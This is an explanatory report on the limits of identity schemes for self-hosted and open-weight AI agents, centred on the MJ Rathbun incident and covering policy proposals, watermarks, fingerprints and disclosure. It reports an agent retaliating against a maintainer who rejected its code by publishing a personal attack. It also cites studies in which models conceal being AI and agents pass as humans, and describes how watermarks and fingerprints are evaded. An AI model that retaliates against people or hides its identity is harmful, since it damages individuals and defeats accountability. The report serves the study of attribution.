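# Limits of identity schemes for open-weight, self-hosted and noncompliant AI agents

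## What agent identity schemes do and which agents fall outside them

An identity scheme for AI agents is a set of rules, credentials and registers that let an agent show other parties who or what it is, and who answers for it. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions, such as browsing, sending messages or buying, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and controls its instructions and tools. Identity schemes exist largely for attribution, which means linking an observed action to the operator responsible for it. For example, a bank wants to know whose money an agent is moving, and a person injured by an agent's actions needs to know whom to sue.

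Work on these schemes is recent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the subject kept coming up at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Besides liability, she gives other motives for identifying agents, such as helping a service deal with them more efficiently or tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. But the schemes depend on operators taking part, and many don't, some because nobody offers them a credential and others because they don't want one. An unidentified agent is one that presents no credential another party can check, whatever the reason. A noncompliant operator is one who could meet an identity requirement but chooses not to.

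### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's work and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

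Much of the agent's activity was public. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed to the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, and to the agent's reply there, which linked to the attack. The account's profile also included crab and lobster emoji, a hint that the agent ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free software that, according to the study *Agents of Chaos*, connects language models to lasting memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels.

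So Shambaugh could see what the agent had done and make a good guess at the software, but he could not tell who ran the agent or which model had produced the text. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the operator and the model as unidentified in *Incident 1373*.

### How a scheme works when everyone takes part

A credential has to attach to something, and an agent has several parts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a language model inside a layer of software called a harness. The model repeatedly plans a step, which the harness turns into an action before feeding the result back to the model. The model and the harness can come from different suppliers and run on different machines. Thousands of people can also use the same combination for different purposes,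 so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. It compares identifying instances to using number plates, which tie a particular car to a person through a register.

The process has four steps.

1. An issuer checks who the operator is and gives the agent a credential, a piece of data that other parties can verify. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding: authenticating a legal identity, then linking it to an agent or its actions.
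2. The agent presents the credential when it contacts a service.
3. The service checks that the credential is genuine and still valid, then decides what to allow. It may give identified agents better access, which creates a compliant tier, or it may refuse every agent it has not positively identified, a policy known as default-deny.
4. If something goes wrong, the service or a court turns to the issuer, who can name the operator or suspend the credential.

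These schemes do not require agents to display their operators' names publicly. Chan and colleagues stress that the issuer can reserve the name for authorised parties, such as a court, or confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. A credential also does not show that an agent is safe. Claims about its tools or how independently it may act are handled separately, through certification, although an agent ID can contain both identity information and certified claims. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is making a request does little to help a service decide whether to grant it.

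If GitHub had required such a credential in February 2026, Shambaugh still would not have known the operator's name, but he would have had somewhere to send a complaint, and the issuer could have suspended the agent that day. Instead, the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Where the steps break down

A self-hosted agent, whose controlling software runs on machines the operator controls, may never be issued a credential. A company that runs agents for its customers has customer accounts and can act as issuer, but OpenClaw has no company in that role. It is free and runs on the user's own device, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains, or on a virtual machine in the cloud, according to *Agents Unleashed*, so a person can install it without giving anyone their name. Shambaugh observed that no central actor can shut these agents down, since the software is already on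 hundreds of thousands of personal computers. An independent issuer could still offer credentials to these operators, but they would have to ask for them.

A credential can also disappear between the agent and the service, through no fault of the operator. Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls it, but they also note that metadata can be stripped from content and that watermarks may be removable. If one relay drops the tag, the person who answers sees an anonymous call. Labels on text are even easier to lose. If the post about Shambaugh had carried a signed label, anyone who pasted its words into a forum would have left the label behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that participants in an institute workshop wanted identity markers that travel with an agent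 from system to system, which would require each system to preserve them. Chan and colleagues raise one alternative, a trusted intermediary that holds the identity information separately.

Some operators refuse to take part even when an issuer exists and the route is intact. They decline to register or tell the agent to withhold its credential. Eggert, in *Stop fighting bots make them citizens*, points out that nothing forces agents to identify themselves and that malicious ones will not. He adds that agents working through an ordinary browser produce traffic that is technically indistinguishable from a person's, a strong claim that not every website defender would accept.

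These cases look the same to the service because each request arrives without a valid credential. A rule that punishes missing credentials therefore affects operators who had nowhere to get one and operators whose credential a relay dropped, as well as those who refused. MJ Rathbun belongs mainly with the agents that had no issuer. It is unknown whether its operator would have registered if asked, though their later conduct gives some reason to doubt it.

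### Self-hosted software does not always mean a local model

Many self-hosted agents still depend on a model vendor, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access through accounts. Codingfield's *A Week with OpenClaw* (2026) describes running the software on a dedicated machine and giving it no credentials except API keys, the secret codes that identify an account to a vendor. The blogger began with the free tier of the Qwen model and soon hit its limits. Even a free tier normally involves an account, so the vendor can record which account sent each request.

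An agent can also run without a vendor. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. OODA Loop's *Shadow agents* includes a developer's account of an agent whose model, reasoning loop and tools all ran on his laptop, with no calls to the cloud. No AI company had a record of his requests or the agent's responses.

Attribution depends on where the model runs. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting service has an account with that service, much as they would with the vendor of a proprietary model. Running the model locally removes the vendor's records but not those held by other services. If the developer's laptop agent had opened code requests on GitHub, GitHub would have had an account and a login history for it.

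MJ Rathbun's operator self-hosted the agent but apparently relied on outside companies for its models. In Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator describes an OpenClaw installation on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts and several models from several providers. The operator switched between providers so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Each company would have held only part of the record, and it would take an investigator with legal powers to combine the parts.

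### What an agent needs from others

An agent that acts on the world depends on some things outside itself. The table lists what it needs, who can supply it, and what was public about each item in the MJ Rathbun case.

| Need | Usual supplier | Records the supplier may hold | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A vendor, or the operator's own copy | Account, prompts and outputs; none if the model is local | Several models from several providers |
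| Computing power | A hosting company, or the operator's own hardware | Customer details, payments, times of use | A virtual machine and a rented server |
| A network connection | An internet provider or hosting company | Subscriber and network address | Not public |
| Accounts | Websites, email services, code hosts | Sign-up details and login history | crabby-rathbun on GitHub, with a blog on GitHub's servers |
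| Money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Payer's name, often verified | Not public |
| A counterparty | Whoever the agent deals with | The messages or goods exchanged | Shambaugh and other maintainers |

Some of these needs lead to a chokepoint, a service that many agents need and few firms supply. A rule placed on that service also binds operators who never agreed to it. Banks are a familiar example because they already have to verify a customer's identity before serving them, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Other needs have substitutes, such as residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from an ordinary household.

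Accounts often link an agent to its operator, even when nobody intended them to. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, warns that OpenClaw by default has the same privileges as the user who installs it, and can read the keys and login tokens it stores. An agent that logs in with its operator's own token appears to the service as the operator, so its actions are easy to attribute. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent separate accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking and also meant that Shambaugh could trace the agent only to a made-up name.

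In his second post, Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind the machine. This was true for him, but probably not for GitHub, the hosting company or the model providers, whose records he could not access.

### How the operator came forward

Shambaugh did have the agent's public activity on GitHub. With a reader's help, he reconstructed a 59-hour stretch of work, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with the attack published eight hours in. In his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, he treats this regular activity, day and night, as good evidence that the software was acting autonomously. The activity didn't help him find the operator's name, so he asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they liked. They could prove they ran it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

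A key posted from the right account proves control of the agent but does not connect the agent to a legal person, the link an injured party would need. When the operator came forward in a statement on the agent's own blog, the post likewise showed only that the writer could publish there, and the writer gave no name. They called the project a social experiment, denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports, apologized "if" the experiment had caused personal harm.

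Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He had no logs of activity outside GitHub to help him narrow this down. The operator then deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, which presumably held the best evidence on the question, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account. He had also found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

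### Four kinds of unidentified operator

People run unidentified agents for very different reasons, and an identity requirement would affect them differently.

Some users have harmless reasons for wanting privacy. Flanagan imagines someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and others who are managing an illness or looking for new work without telling their current clients. She worries that identifiers would let different services piece together one person's activities. A credential that confirmed that someone was responsible for the agent, without naming them, might suit these users if services could not use it to link their visits.

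Careless operators aren't particularly trying to hide. They start an agent and stop paying attention. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, said they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on its work. Such operators might well register if the software prompted them during installation, but they would probably not look for a register on their own.

An evasive operator tries to avoid recognition without necessarily intending a crime, for example by having an agent pass as a human visitor on a site that bars bots. The MJ Rathbun case is harder to classify. Separate accounts are sensible security practice, and someone worried about privacy might spread their requests over several vendors. But the operator said they did so to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing, and they stayed anonymous after the harm was public. It is perhaps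 fairest to say that the operator was careless about the agent while protecting themselves.

Criminal operators use agents for fraud, extortion or break-ins. Charles (2026) reported in *This Hacker Let His Rogue AI Program Do All the Work*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that a Chinese hacker had used autonomous agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies with minimal effort. Someone willing to commit such crimes has little to fear from an added penalty for not registering an agent, and has good reason to keep their name off it.

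## Four views of what identity requirements can achieve

Most people who write about agent identity accept that criminals will not volunteer to register their agents. They disagree about whether anyone can force them to, and about whether a scheme that misses them is still worth having. Some writers think identity requirements can reach only willing operators. Others think banks, hosting companies and large websites can force unwilling operators to identify themselves. A third group expects most operators to join without force because identified agents will get better service. A fourth would limit what any agent can do, identified or not. Some writers hold two of these views.

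### Nobody can make a self-hosted agent carry an identity

Reid and colleagues put this view most directly in their August 2026 study of agents that meet on the open internet, where the organisations behind them have not agreed to common rules. Companies that issue credentials to their own agents have no incentive to do the same for agents they do not control, which leaves self-hosted agents with "no comparable issuer". A significant share of agents do not carry a verifiable identity, and Reid and colleagues conclude that "no participant can compel them to".

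The technical standards for agent credentials are already mature, but agents lack an issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare the situation to website encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that became the nearly universal issuer of the certificates websites need for secure connections. No organisation does the same for agents, and Reid and colleagues think no single one has the standing or the funding to start. They suggest that a standards body might do it with government money, though none has agreed to.

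A free issuer would do little about operators who don't want a credential, because their agents can use the websites built for people without declaring themselves. Services try to keep agents out with puzzles meant to be easy only for humans, but Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly solve them. An agent without a fixed identity can cheat one counterparty and approach the next under a new name. One operator can also use many names at once. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 90 agents per person.

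So the study advises organisations to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary. It still recommends that they give their own agents credentials, since this helps them deal with others who use the same standards.

Reid and colleagues' claim that nobody can compel an agent to carry an identity applies only to compulsion by companies and voluntary coalitions. They leave questions of law to legal scholars and regulators, and they do not examine people who break rules they have agreed to. They show that an industry group cannot force a hobbyist to register, but they leave open whether a government could do so by regulating the companies the hobbyist depends on.

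### Suppliers can demand what operators would not volunteer

Other writers favor applying identity requirements at chokepoints such as banks, hosting companies and large websites. These companies can refuse to serve an operator until they know who the operator is, and regulators can write rules for a limited number of them instead of finding every operator.

The case is easiest to make for payments because banks already carry out KYC checks. As Chan and colleagues point out, what an agent does through a bank account is therefore attributable by default to the account holder. *Know your agent*, a paper on financial services, argues that financial companies already need to know their customers, the businesses they deal with and their employees, and now need to know their customers' agents as well. The paper presents identity as what would let agents use financial services, but banks can also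 use it to turn away agents that lack one.

Governments and payment companies are moving in this direction. The payments company GoCardless reports in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* that a forthcoming UK consultation will build a "trust framework" for payments by agents, covering who is liable, how agents identify themselves and how machines authenticate each other. In the United States, Daly (2026) reports in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* that Visa and Kinexys, a J.P. Morgan business, are among the companies testing know-your-agent controls.

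Computing power is another possible point of control. Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors could check whether a cloud company runs only agents that have passed certain safety standards. A similar audit could check whether the company knows who its customers are. But Chan and colleagues add that auditing cloud companies may not work if many people modify and run their own agents, which is what OpenClaw's users do.

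Large websites can act without any new law. Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and publicly cited Muse's lack of transparency as the reason. Webster (2026) argues in *Why AI Agents Will Live or Die on Permission* that agents' "free ride is ending" and that those that last will be the ones websites invite in.

A chokepoint only works if operators have no easy substitute, and how easily they can find one may differ between servers, payments and websites. Its usefulness also depends on what the supplier can see. A bank knows whose account paid for something but may not know that software made the payment. This could be enough for attribution, since a bank card payment for MJ Rathbun's rented server would probably have led a court to a name. But publishing the attack on Shambaugh did not require a payment, so no payment check could have stopped it.

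### Better access will bring operators in

Chan and colleagues also offer the main argument for a voluntary scheme. In January 2025, they suggested that people and companies dealing with agents could start asking for IDs as agents take on more complex work. Customers may be more willing to hire an agent if a real person answers for it, just as passengers are more willing to ride with a stranger whom a ride-hailing company has checked. Platforms also have reason to ask for IDs, because they can make fraud harder. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through many fake accounts, which is harder when each account needs a verified person.

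Services could also reward identified agents directly. Chan and colleagues describe separate channels for agents, with simpler pages, shorter delays and higher request limits. An operator might register to get work done faster. If enough services did this, operators who stayed out would lose business. Web encryption spread partly through similar pressure, since browsers warn visitors about sites that lack it.

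The paper is a research agenda and mostly predicts what "could" happen. It also acknowledges obstacles. An ID is useful only if others recognise it, so the first operators to register get little in return. A service that deals only with agents can require an ID from every visitor, but most websites also receive requests from ordinary programs, which have no ID.

Chan and colleagues also thought that timing mattered. In early 2025 agents struggled with websites designed for people, so a channel designed for agents would have been an obvious attraction. The researchers warned that this might soon change, and a small test from September 2026 suggests that it has. Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, had built a tool that gives the dates of household rubbish collections in the UK, with a website for people, an interface for programs and another for agents. He asked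 a friend in the US to have Muse look up a date. As he recounts in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (2026), Muse used the website as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent. This was one agent on one task, but Meta could easily have given Muse a credential, and the channel for agents was open and free.

Voluntary badges can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A badge is most useful to people who have trouble earning trust in other ways, so a register of agents would need real checks before its members deserved better treatment.

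### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, is the most developed legislative version of the voluntary bargain. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Senate's record, he introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, without cosponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The June draft covers agents that users have authorised to act for them on large online platforms, for example by shopping, posting or changing account settings.

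1. The provider of an agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may allow providers to register by attesting to their own compliance. It or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. In return, the agent gets guaranteed access to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Each platform must maintain an interface where agents can act on the same terms as the user.
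3. Platforms may set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must explain why and report the refusal to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.
4. Platforms may refuse any agent whose provider has not registered. The FTC can also remove providers whose agents break the rules, for example by sharing users' data for advertising or failing to keep records of what they did.

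Warner's own case for the bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. Senator Warner's office (2026) argues that startups would be able to "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies", and that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must act in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning in the user's interest. Platforms have commercial reasons to keep rivals' agents out, and the bill would take away much of their power to do so while still letting them exclude unregistered agents.

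The June draft defines "provider" to include "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Someone running OpenClaw at home could therefore register and claim the same access as a company's customers. This would partly fill the gap that Reid and colleagues describe, because the FTC would keep a register open to people whom no commercial issuer serves. The home user would also take on a company's duties, including keeping real-time records and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. As the only user, they would mostly owe these duties to themselves, which suggests that the drafters had businesses in mind.

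Home users' status is less clear under the July bill, S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill keeps the main parts of the draft, including registration, guaranteed access and the FTC's power to deregister providers. But its description does not mention people who run their own agents, and says the bill "assumes consumers will obtain agents from third-party providers". If Warner dropped the June definition, a home user might have no way to register, and platforms could then refuse their agent for being unregistered.

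The bill also has a gap that matters more for noncompliant operators. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user on the platform. The bill is written for agents that enter through a separate "door", and under the June draft only agents that use the door have to register. An operator who sends an agent through the ordinary website loses the guarantee of access, but the agent may get in anyway. The draft also allows platforms to refuse unregistered agents but does not require them to, so a platform could keep admitting an agent after the FTC removed its provider from the register.

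The MJ Rathbun case shows how much such a law would miss. The agent had its own GitHub account and was not managing one for a person, so it may not have met the bill's definition. Even if it had, its operator could have skipped registration and hoped that GitHub would not object.

### Limit the action, whoever is behind it

Loosemore starts from the possibility that a service never knows it is dealing with an agent, because an agent working in the customer's own browser or phone may send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the customer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes spot these agents, but it can't reliably tell whether the customer authorised their actions.

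*Know Your Agent* (2026), an August briefing by Loosemore that shares its title with the financial services paper, recommends two kinds of control. When an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its owner has allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. Before any action with serious consequences, the service should also set limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a new request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits apply even when the agent has no evidence of identity.

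Suppose a thief's agent gets into a customer's account at an online shop and looks to the shop like the customer. A £100 daily spending cap limits the first day's loss. If the agent enters a new delivery address, the shop asks the customer to confirm it by phone, and the customer can refuse. If an order does get through, a receipt alerts the customer, and the shop can cancel the order before it ships. The shop can do all this without knowing that software placed the order or who was running it.

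These controls work even if no one else adopts them, unlike an ID. A shop that adds a spending cap is safer immediately, without having to wait for agents to carry credentials. Chan and colleagues likewise say that "rollbacks", their term for tools that undo an agent's actions, are useful immediately even if few services have them.

Loosemore wants services to prepare for a future in which agents identify themselves as well as for one in which they don't, so he is not against identity checks. Early payment schemes suggest that his approach can work for purchases, but he does not know whether it will suit benefits, health care or housing. He also does not expect it to solve the problem of volume. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. Those objections came from people using AI, and each could be legitimate.

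Action limits mainly protect people from their own agents, or from someone who has taken over their account. They do less when the account belongs to the person causing the harm. A fraudster will approve any confirmation request, and can get around a spending cap by opening more accounts. With a cap of £100 a day on each account, 50 accounts allow £5,000 a day. To prevent this, the shop has to know that the same person controls all 50 accounts, which means checking identities.

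Some harms are also hard to cap or undo. GitHub could have deleted the post about Shambaugh, but people would already have read it. A request for confirmation would have gone to an operator who had told the agent to stop asking. And limits on actions don't help an injured person find out whom to sue.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

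- **Can open software carry identification?** If developers could build a credential into OpenClaw or an open-weight model in a way that users could not easily remove, self-hosted agents would no longer need to seek out an issuer. If removing it is easy, it will reach only people who leave the default settings alone.
- **Does each chokepoint hold?** A rule for cloud companies means little to someone whose model runs on a laptop, and a rule for banks means little to someone who can pay another way. The answer could be yes for payments and no for computing power.
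- **How much does disguise cost?** Operators have little reason to register for better access if their agents can cheaply pass as human visitors. If disguise is expensive or unreliable, even operators who dislike registering may decide that it is worth it.
- **Can investigators find an operator afterwards?** Accounts, payments and server records may already be enough to identify most people who cause serious harm. In that case a credential would mainly save time. Where the records run out, services have to rely more on checks made in advance and on limits to what an agent can do.
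- **Does a partial scheme reduce harm?** It could do a lot of good if most harm comes from careless operators who would register when prompted. If most of it comes from criminals, the scheme could burden everyone else and leave the worst agents as they were.

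## Building identification into open models and agent software

If developers built identification into open-weight models and agent software, a self-hosted agent would have it as soon as its operator installed it. They could put it in the wording of a model's output, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its answers about itself, or the software that sends its requests. Self-hosters control the software, and also the model if it is local, so they can remove any of these forms of identification. Some forms take more effort to remove than others, and some disappear by accident when people adapt a model for their own use.

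### Watermarks in a model's text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers don't notice but a detector can find. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. In the most common type of watermark, software uses a secret key to put some of the vocabulary on a "green list" and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. The list changes with the preceding text, so no single word becomes suspiciously common.

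Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. A 200-token passage written by a person will contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A watermarked model might produce 90, and the probability of a person's passage containing that many by chance is less than one in a hundred million. Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 20-token message, the same proportion would be 9 green tokens, and about 4% of human messages of that length would contain at least that many by chance.

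A company that runs a model on its own servers can watermark the text by biasing the model's choice of each token. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run an open-weight model control that step and can leave the bias out. The developer therefore has to build the bias into the weights.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) marks a model's text by changing the model's final layer, which produces the token scores. The developer releases the changed weights and keeps the originals private. To test a passage, the developer calculates how likely each token is under both versions and averages log(p_marked / p_original) over the passage. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote it. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, the test caught at least 99% of marked ones. At that threshold,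 a forum with 100,000 human posts a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

The method doesn't work for models whose unmarked weights are already public. Anyone can still download and run them, so a new watermark would reach only operators who chose a newer, marked model.

### What happens when people modify the model

People often fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further on a smaller set of texts, for example to improve their German or mathematics. They also compress models to fit on ordinary computers. Gloaguen and colleagues made such changes to watermarked copies of Meta's Llama 2 and measured how much of the text generated by the changed copies they could still detect. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, did similar work on the newer Llama 3.1. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026),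 in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested OpenStamp independently.

| Study | Watermark | Change to the model | Marked text still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Green-list mark, 99% detected at first | Compression | 98–99% |
| | | 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% |
| | | 2,500 steps of the same | 22% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Green-list mark, about 98% detected at first | Fine-tuning on one subject or language | 15–25% within it, 28–40% elsewhere |
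| Bakshi and colleagues | OpenStamp | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 100% of news text, 70% of chat answers |
| Shekhar and colleagues | OpenStamp | Compression or removal of 30% of weights | 86–95% |
| | | 500 steps of light fine-tuning on web text | 29% and 12% on two models |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, while Scharff's and Bakshi's teams allowed 1%, and Shekhar and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, compared with 200 in the OpenStamp paper. But the results consistently show that compression does little harm to the mark, while fine-tuning can do a lot. The mark also fades fastest in the kind of text used for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes a model to review code would probably lose most of the mark in its code reviews.

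Shekhar and colleagues explain the loss mathematically. If the watermark adds *d* to each token's score and fine-tuning adds *r*, the average evidence per token changes by roughly the covariance of *d* and *r*. The evidence falls when fine-tuning favours tokens that the watermark had disfavoured, which can happen even if the person fine-tuning the model doesn't know about the watermark.

Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, also weakens watermarks. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They simulated merges while training a watermark, which raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. *MarkTune* (2025) describes another watermark that starts out stronger and remains substantially detectable after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. Watermarks are improving, but someone who wants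 to avoid one can still easily switch to an unmarked model.

Agents are also hard to identify by watermark because much of what they do involves little text. An agent that buys a pair of shoes may write nothing except a delivery address. Even a perfect watermark would show only which model wrote a passage, not who was running the model. A developer could give each downloader a differently marked copy, but if a downloader shared theirs, the mark would still identify that downloader rather than the person using the copy.

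### Fingerprints in the weights

A fingerprint lets a developer recognise its own model after someone else has modified or renamed it. It is often a secret question that only that model answers in a particular way. In 2024, public testing of this kind showed that the model Llama3-V was derived, without credit, from another open model, and its makers withdrew it.

Fingerprints generally survive fine-tuning better than watermarks do. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested ten fingerprinted copies of each of several models, and nearly all copies of the larger models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a fingerprint passed all 57 tests, which covered 19 conditions on each of three models. *SELF* (2025) reads a fingerprint directly from the weights and still recognised Llama 2 after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance.

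Deliberate evasion is harder to withstand. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes by acting as a host trying to hide which model it was running. Eight schemes failed on every secret question, and the other two failed on 94% and 65% of them. The models remained useful to ordinary customers throughout.

A website visited by an agent would struggle to use a fingerprint anyway. The website would have to send the model a secret question, and the operator's software controls what reaches the model and what comes back. The alternative, checking the weights directly, requires a copy of them. Fingerprints are therefore more useful to a developer checking a rival's product, or to an investigator who already has the operator's computer, than to someone trying to find the operator.

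### Models that say they are AI

Developers can also train a model to say that it is an AI whenever asked. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach, mainly because companies that build products on a model can leave out the labels that its developer shows on its own website. Behaviour trained into the model should in principle stay with it wherever it is used.

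The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six text models, including open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They asked each model 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each. When the instructions only described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed nearly every time. When given a human character to play, most of them disclosed less than 50% of the time. When told to hide that it was an AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a contrary instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but not above 25%.

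Operators can suppress disclosure without meaning to deceive anyone. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that 16 open-weight models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers under neutral instructions. When assigned a professional persona, such as a financial adviser or neurosurgeon, they acknowledged it in 36% of answers to questions about their knowledge and expertise.

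People also have to ask whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) showed 784 people in 49 countries conversations that might be with an AI and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Across 17 text models given those direct questions, disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%.

Better training might make disclosure harder to suppress. Gausen and colleagues suggest teaching models to treat disclosure as fixed while letting operators change style and character. But this would not have helped Shambaugh, who already knew he was dealing with an AI agent and wanted to know whose it was.

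### Signatures and labels in agent software

The software around the model can identify an agent without relying on the model. It can digitally sign each web request with a private key that only the agent's side holds. The website checks the signature with the matching public key.

Some companies that run agents already build in identification. Willison found in August 2025 that ChatGPT's agent labelled its requests as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser but also signed them as chatgpt.com. Cloudflare, which rents out browsers for automated use, adds identifying information to their requests that customers cannot remove. OpenAI and Cloudflare can enforce this because the software runs on their own machines.

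If the developers of self-hosted software such as OpenClaw put one signing key in its public code, anyone could copy the key and use it to sign requests from other software. Each installation would need to create its own key. A website could then tell when two requests came from the same installation, but it would still need an issuer to connect the key with a person.

The usual default is much less informative than a signature. Web requests normally carry a short text label naming the software that sent them. Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript programs, labels requests from its built-in web function "node" unless the developer changes it. Its documentation recommends that automated visitors give a name and contact details, but leaves this to the developer. OpenClaw's defaults evidently gave Shambaugh no label he could check, since his best clue to the software was the emoji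 on the agent's profile.

Someone with basic programming skills may need only a few minutes to remove a signature from open software by deleting the relevant lines, and can then publish the edited copy for everyone else. Users of that copy depend on someone to keep adding the original project's security fixes to it.

The four methods fail in different circumstances. MJ Rathbun's operator used several models from several providers, which would have interrupted any watermark but not a signature from the agent software.

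| Method | What it can show | After a change of model | After someone edits the agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Which model wrote a text | Lost unless the new model has one | Remains unless the software rewrites the text |
| Fingerprint | Which model is running | Lost unless the new model has one | Remains in the weights, but the software can block the test |
| Trained disclosure | That the speaker is an AI | Depends on the new model | One added instruction can suppress it |
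| Signature | Which installation sent a request | Remains | Lost if the edit removes it |

### What licences require

A few open-weight licences require disclosure. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, requires users who publish generated text to say that a machine produced it. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.1 forbids users to present the model's output as human-written. Neither rule requires the operator to give a name. Many other models, including much of Alibaba's Qwen family, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such rule.

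A licence can give a developer grounds to act against a business that openly sells a product built on its model. It is less useful against a hobbyist running the model on a laptop, because the developer has to find that person before it can enforce the licence.

### The case for defaults that people can remove

Identification that is on by default could still cover careless operators, even if anyone can switch it off. OpenClaw, for example, could create a key during installation, ask for a contact address and sign the agent's work unless the user objected. People with complaints could write to that address, and users who needed privacy could provide a forwarding address.

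No one knows how many operators would leave the setting on. Some indirect evidence suggests that people keep defaults. According to Node.js's documentation, some web servers reject requests with common default labels, which they would have little reason to do if hardly any programs sent them. Most watermarks survive compression, so a home user who only compresses a model to fit a laptop would normally keep its watermark. But someone who downloads a merged model may get one that has already lost its watermark, without having chosen to remove it.

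A default label might fail if websites block every request labelled as coming from an agent, because even operators who had never thought about the label would then have a reason to remove it. The default would last only if websites treated labelled agents at least as well as unlabelled ones. MJ Rathbun's operator might have removed the label anyway, having already taken the trouble to give the agent separate accounts.

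### How a willing self-hoster could enrol

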